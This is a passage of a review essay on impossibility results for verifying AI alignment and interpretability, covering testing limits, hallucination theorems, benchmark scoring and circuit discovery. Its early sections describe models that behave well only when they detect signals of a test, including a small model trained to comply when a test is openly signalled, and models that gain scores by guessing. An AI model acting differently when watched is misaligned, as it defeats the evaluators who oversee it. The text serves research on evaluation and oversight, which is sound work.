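- The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a finite number of situations.
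- The system's behaviour can depend on signals that tend to accompany tests.
- Two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently in others.

The tester then can't tell which of the two systems is being tested, because any given set of results is equally likely from either. If only one is aligned, the tests can't determine whether the system being tested is aligned.

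The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The second assumption isn't strictly necessary, since a system can behave differently on untested inputs without detecting anything about the tests. It still matters in practice because it explains why running more tests of the same kind may not help.

Santos-Grueiro describes three agents that each have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The grid's bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts the agents meet later. The first agent avoids lava regardless. The second needs the guardrails to find its way, and the third takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few of them. All three cross safely in the tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled a test, and its behaviour changed when the prompt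 only implied one. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

A second result in the paper is more useful to engineers. The probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's surroundings reveal about whether it is in a test. When I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. In the lava example, I is about 0.22, so the limit is 66 points, although the guardrails could cause a difference of at most 50. Engineers can lower I by making tests look more like real use.

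If tests were a random sample of real use and the system couldn't distinguish the two, a developer who ran 3,000 tests without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure rate in real use was below about 0.1%. This is a useful guarantee, but it doesn't identify which inputs would cause any remaining failures.

### The argument against certificates

Agarwal argues that no checking procedure can be at once sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time for a system of any size). The first of the paper's two theorems limits analysis and rests on the results about undecidability and NP-hardness. According to the second, which limits testing, a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and there will always be an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave identically on all of them.

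The proof of the second theorem has a gap. Agarwal defines a checker as something that receives the system itself, but the proof lets it only try inputs and look at outputs. A checker that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The simple sign checker did this when it proved a division safe for lists of every length.

In Agarwal's own example, each system has a threshold between 0 and 1, outputs 1 for any input above it and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that tests outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But a checker that can read the threshold needs no tests, and a tester who can't read it needs only one test, at 0.05, unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also calculates how many aligned systems a tester must wrongly reject after a given number of tests,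 but the calculation works only if someone sets the standard for alignment after the tester has chosen the tests.

The first theorem is enough to show that the three-way conflict still holds for neural networks, if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. Builders of program checkers face a similar choice and accept false alarms, missed faults or long running times.

Agarwal also tried to confirm the conflict on a real network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, sound method, which tracks a range of possible values through each layer, certified areas of up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive at 64% or more. This shows only that the method is imprecise. Thirty-two units can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, which a computer could check exactly in moments. The network was only 95% accurate,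 so it may have output less than 0.5 somewhere in the region.

The same method can work better when engineers plan for it. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues used it during training to make the finished networks easier to check. Programmers do something similar when they write loops that the Linux verifier can analyze.

Agarwal asks developers to state with each safety claim which of the three properties they give up, which inputs the claim covers and what lies outside it. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but notes that it came from internal tests and doesn't establish a limit on the model's behaviour outside them. The disclosures Agarwal proposes would be sensible even without a theorem to justify them.

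### Why language models make up facts

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues give a slightly stronger version of this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

One way to prove it is to number all possible language models and all possible questions. We then count an answer to the tenth question as right only if none of the first ten models would give it, and do the same for every other question. The tenth model is therefore wrong about the tenth question and every later one, and every other model is wrong from the question with its own number onward.

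These "right answers" have nothing to do with facts about the world. The construction also has to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer to infinitely many questions, since a model that always gave this reply would otherwise never hallucinate. Refusing to answer therefore avoids the impossibility, as it does for program checkers.

Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 characters, but they would make up fewer than one in a million of the questions asked. They prove that, with enough accurate training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as we like. They conclude that we should attribute hallucinations that cause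 trouble in practice to the data or the training method, not to the theorem.

That seems right, but their positive result is not very practical either. It assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, the training data must cover nearly every question people are likely to ask.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative limit in 2024. It applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to calibrated models, meaning here those that give statements probabilities matching how often such statements occur. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about a fifth of the birthday mentions in new text will concern people whose birthdays the training text left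 out. A calibrated model must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell the right date from more than 360 wrong ones, so nearly all its statements of those birthdays will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's result assumes ideal training data without errors, but Suzuki and colleagues set it aside on the ground that it concerns training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible, because fewer facts appear only once as the data grow. A developer can also avoid the limit by giving up calibration, for example by training the model further to answer "I don't know".

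In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that hallucinations survive this further training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses.

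"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose three. An answer with probability p of being right would then score p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. This is an argument about incentives, not an impossibility theorem, and the paper says that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

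### Guessing rates and scoring

About ten weeks later, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, released *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark with this kind of scoring. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Like Kalai and colleagues, the firm says in its announcement that other benchmarks encourage guessing, but it does not mention a theorem.

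The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% in September for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

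The theorems can't explain such large differences between models facing similar questions. Google's rate also fell quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis removed some questions in October 2026, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with Gemini 4's 4%, but the fall from 88% is far too large for that to matter much.

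A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, but these figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of more than 50%. The measure is also a little harsh, because it depends only on whether an answer turns out to be right. A model that answers only when it is 80% sure will still get a fifth of its answers wrong, and each of those errors counts as a hallucination.

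Benchmark makers have changed their scoring to some extent. In June 2026 the firm's main index, which combines ten scores, gave a weight of 8% to accuracy on these questions and 4% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even this small weight can give a model a higher score for declining to guess. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. Guessing would raise its accuracy by 8 points, adding 0.64 points to its index score, while declining to guess would lower its hallucination rate from 100% to zero, adding 4 points. However, two other tests in the index, with a combined weight of 18%, still gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The firm's version of a legal benchmark is stricter and now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

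Developers have begun to report hallucination rates themselves, but it is hard to tell whether they have changed the scoring they use in training. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then a different figure. Days later, Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, which shows how much these figures depend on the test. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 92%, although OpenAI released it well after its own researchers had explained the problem with rewarding guesses.

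The argument about scoring may have influenced Artificial Analysis, which repeated it, but there is no sign that the impossibility proofs did. Developers also have sufficient reason to reduce invented facts because customers complain about them.

### Whether alignment can be solved

Großmann's position paper of November 2026 uses several of these theorems to argue that alignment isn't solvable even for a fixed target. Großmann accepts that they are worst-case results, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst cases. Rare failures also add up. A model that fails once in a million conversations fails a thousand times a day if it has a billion conversations a day. Failures may spread if systems copy themselves, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

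This argument is stronger for models that face attackers or could cause catastrophes. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, so they may find in a day an input that random tests would almost never include. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers would want a failure rate too low to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion, they would need about three billion representative tests without a failure.

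But the theorems rule out only a procedure that works for every system, and a developer has to deal with one system at a time. They also don't set a minimum failure rate for that system, as the fall in Google's guessing rate illustrates. Airbus proved that its flight control software was free of run-time errors without a universal program checker, and it didn't treat that proof as a guarantee that the aircraft was safe. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would similarly check an AI system against a written specification and a model of the world. Großmann rightly objects that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, but every engineering proof depends on its assumptions in the same way.

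This answer works better for frequent, minor failures than for rare, catastrophic ones. Nobody can currently show that a very capable model will never fail catastrophically, so developers should also limit the damage that any one failure can do. Großmann similarly recommends continuous monitoring and institutions that can recover from failures, and warns against delaying these measures until there is a complete solution. Großmann also accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, a more moderate position than the paper's title suggests. The recommendations would make sense even if alignment were decidable, because a checker that took centuries to finish would leave developers with the same risk.

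## Impossibility results in interpretability

Because tests can't show what a model does on inputs nobody has tried, some researchers look inside the model instead. This field, called interpretability, ranges from scoring how much each part of an input contributed to an answer to working out the steps a network performs.

### Crediting each feature

A feature attribution method gives each feature of an input a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant whether earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with two properties can do no better than guessing at such questions:

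- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up a separate score for each feature, each feature's attribution depends on its own score alone.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including piecewise linear ones. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

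To see the problem, suppose a model approves loans using only one feature, income. The applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000. The attribution for income must then be the applicant's chance of approval minus the average chance for the two people in the baseline. The table gives four possible models, in which the chance of approval changes in a straight line between the incomes shown.

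| Model | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | +35 points |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A, make no difference under B and hurt under C, but the attribution is zero in all three cases. Under D the attribution is strongly positive, but a raise would hurt. The attribution depends on how the model treats people who earn $20,000 and $80,000, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

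The general proof also relies on the fact that, however the model behaves near the applicant, we can choose its behaviour further away to produce any attribution we like. If a test based on attributions has at least a 90% chance of detecting any model that responds to small changes in a feature, it will also wrongly flag some model that doesn't respond to them at least 90% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the attributions with how the model's output changed when they changed one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, such as its slope, did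 much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

A 2021 study of cancer trials used Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, to judge how eligibility rules affected a measure of patients' survival. It took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect. The theorem shows that the values alone couldn't establish this, though the conclusion may still have been correct.

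The simplest reply is to answer the applicant's question by running the model on an income of $41,000. This changes a condition of the theorem, because the user no longer relies on the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to any combination of small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a 90% chance of detecting a response. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

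*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) drops a different condition, that each feature must have its own score. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features are both present. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1, so separate scores for the two features cannot add up correctly in all three cases. A single score for the pair, subtracted if either feature is missing, is correct in all three. The paper proves that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions avoid the problem.

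### Matching a network to an algorithm

Other researchers test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values between runs. Suppose a network receives four objects and has to decide whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those answers agree. A natural algorithm finds the first two answers separately and then compares them. If the network works this way, some part of its internal activity should hold the first answer. Researchers can replace that part with its value from a run on other objects and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

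To find the part of a network that corresponds to each variable in an algorithm, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activity so that each variable has its own place. Most researchers use only linear maps, but the usual definition of a match, known as causal abstraction, allows any alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this definition and fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it, so a match does not show which of these algorithms the network uses. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output.

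If a layer keeps all the information in the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the layer's activity to whatever makes the network produce that output. The map itself computes the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. In one of their test sentences, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so a language model should predict "Juana" as the next word. With non-linear maps, even untrained models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in up to 100% of tests. In the task with four objects, the answers had seemed to become hard to find in the network's third layer when researchers used linear maps. More powerful maps found them in every layer, so the earlier result may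 have been due to the choice of map rather than the network.

The usual reply is to change a condition by allowing only linear maps. This seems to help, because in the largest language model tested, the linear match improved roughly as the model learned the task. But other researchers have found features that networks don't store linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit they can't justify this formally. Researchers had earlier debated how complicated a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's activity) should be, without reaching agreement.

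Another response is to test the map on different data. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that a learned map will work on other data. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The same maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test data has to differ enough from the training data to reveal the failure.

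### Explanations that fit equally well

As Sutter and colleagues note, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can match the same network, even under strict tests. When several do, the tests cannot identify a single explanation.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how this can happen. The network has two binary inputs, p and q, and six components. It outputs 1 if an odd number of components have the value 1, and 0 otherwise.

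| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | q |
| 2 and 3 | p |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if p and q differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the output is always q. Component 1 alone would give this output, and so would components 2 and 4 together. Both explanations are correct, and testing the output gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Researchers can respond by grouping explanations that make the same predictions and comparing these groups instead of their members. They give up on finding a unique explanation, but they often don't need one. For example, both explanations of the toy network predict its output and show how to disable it. Removing component 1 makes the output 0 for every input, and so does removing components 2 and 4.

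Grouping explanations works less well when they agree on every tested input but disagree on others. A safety auditor most needs an explanation for the untested inputs, and grouping doesn't show which one to believe for those.

### The cost of finding circuits

A circuit is the part of a trained network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers generally look for small circuits because they are easier to understand. A network with 100 components has about 10^30 possible circuits, so nobody can try them all.

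In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this problem. They proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable. Accepting a nearly correct answer doesn't always help. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, an earlier talk about explaining minds by their circuits, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that the task they studied is hard even to approximate.

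These are worst-case results, like Rice's theorem, and researchers do find useful circuits, but the circuits often fall short of what researchers want. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, accounted for all of it and contained nothing unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* showed that a circuit can pass a well-known test of minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also passes.

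In the toy network, components 1, 2 and 3 together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. The circuit still isn't minimal, because removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which gives the right output by itself.

Hadad and colleagues responded to the hardness results by developing methods that find circuits with provable guarantees. The usual approach checks a circuit on sample inputs. Theirs uses a verifier, a program that can prove facts about every input in a region, to show that the circuit's output never differs from the full network's by more than a set amount. They tested both approaches on small image-recognition networks, counting a circuit as robust if it agreed with the network throughout a small region around each image.

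| Dataset | Robust circuits, usual approach | Robust circuits, with verifier | Average time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The usual approach took less than a second on average. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee was the extra time it took.

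In part of this reply, the researchers change a condition by letting users choose how small a circuit must be. The weakest standard, from Adolfi and colleagues, requires only that at least one component be essential. For a network with 1,000 components, finding such a circuit takes on the order of ten checks, while finding one in which every component is essential can take on the order of a million.

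Hadad and colleagues still require the smallest possible circuit, but rely on typical cases being easier than the worst case. They look for small groups of components whose removal always breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does so is a lower limit on the circuit's size. Finding that set is also hard in the worst case, but existing software can often find it. In some runs, the set was itself a working circuit, and therefore the smallest one.

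Verifiers are still too slow for this to help with large language models. The method shows that guarantees are possible for small networks despite the hardness results, but it does not show how far beyond small networks they can extend.

### Replacement networks

A single neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train an interpretable replacement network to imitate one part of the model, and study that network instead. The replacement has many more features than the original part has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the text that activates it.

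*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) tests how reliable feature labels remain when a sentence is reworded. It contains no impossibility theorem. In one example, the labels of the strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen correctly referred to pathogens. After a minor rewording, they referred to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

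The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a sentence, using five families of small models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 features remained in the top 20, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did.

Some of these changes may be accurate, since new wording can also change what the original model does. GPT-2, the oldest of the models, changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the one-word substitutions, so a replacement network that imitated it perfectly would have to change too.

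Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to calculate a limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original anywhere in a small region around a sentence. When they trained a replacement for one layer of GPT-2 to take this limit into account, the limit fell by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee a continued place on the list for only two or three of the 20 strongest features, which the researchers attribute mainly to the fragility of GPT-2.

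This reply improves the system without changing the conditions of any theorem. It also covers one layer at a time. Connecting the guarantees across the whole model would require larger regions, by a factor of about five for the retrained layer.

### Disentanglement, an older case

It is too early to judge how most of these results have affected practice, but one theorem dates from 2018. Researchers wanted to train networks on unlabelled images so that each number in a network's internal representation would stand for one factor, such as an object's size or colour. They hoped this property, called disentanglement, would make models easier to interpret and new tasks easier to learn. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled representations from unlabelled data is impossible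 unless the learning method has an inductive bias that suits the data.

Suppose the size s and brightness b of an object vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. We can define two new factors, (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2. They are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a program could generate exactly the same collection of images from them. But changing either new factor changes both size and brightness. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair of factors produced them, and a summary that separates one pair mixes the factors in the other. The theorem extends this to any independent factors that vary continuously.

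Real images might still have structure that existing methods could exploit, so the researchers trained 12,600 networks to find out. They ran six methods at six settings on seven datasets, repeating each combination with 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

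They also couldn't find a reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels. When they took a setting that had worked on one dataset and used it on another, with a different measure of disentanglement, it did at least as well as a random choice only 55% of the time. They found no reliable sign that disentangled summaries reduced the number of examples needed to learn a new task. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

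Locatello, Bauer and colleagues asked that papers state openly which biases and labels a method relies on. In 2020 they published a summary of these findings for practitioners, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

Much of the later research gave the learner more information than unlabelled, unrelated images. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues published a method that learns from pairs of images that share some of their factors. If two images differ only in brightness, for example, a summary that mixes size with brightness no longer fits as well as one that separates them. The same year, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that factors can become identifiable, apart from some simple transformations, if the learner also sees something related to them, such as a time or a category.

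Locatello and colleagues' proof is the best example in interpretability of a theorem that redirected design, but it was not the only cause of the change. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had proved a similar result in 1999, and by 2016 Hyvärinen was using changes over time to get around it. Other researchers were training on grouped images before Locatello and colleagues published. The 12,600 networks that Locatello's team trained probably persuaded many people who could have dismissed the proof as describing only a worst case. The change was also mostly within research, where people tested these methods largely on simple, artificial images.

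### What laboratories changed

None of these theorems prompted the best-known recent changes in how AI companies validate and report interpretability findings. In March 2025, Anthropic published diagrams of how features in a replacement network combine to produce a language model's answers. Its researchers checked the diagrams by suppressing features in the original model, and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This disclosure is useful, but it came from experience with the method. The same month, a Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a common type of replacement network, after simpler classifiers outperformed them at detecting harmful requests.

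Running a method on an untrained network is a natural precaution after the proof by Sutter and colleagues, and the check predates that proof. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for attribution methods in 2018, and researchers using causal abstraction had found before the proof that random networks sometimes match an algorithm better than chance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose authors include staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also treated validation as an unsolved problem before the proof appeared.

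The results on matching and circuits are recent, so they could still influence laboratories. The attribution theorem has been public since 2022, but SHAP is still one of the most popular ways to explain a model's decisions.
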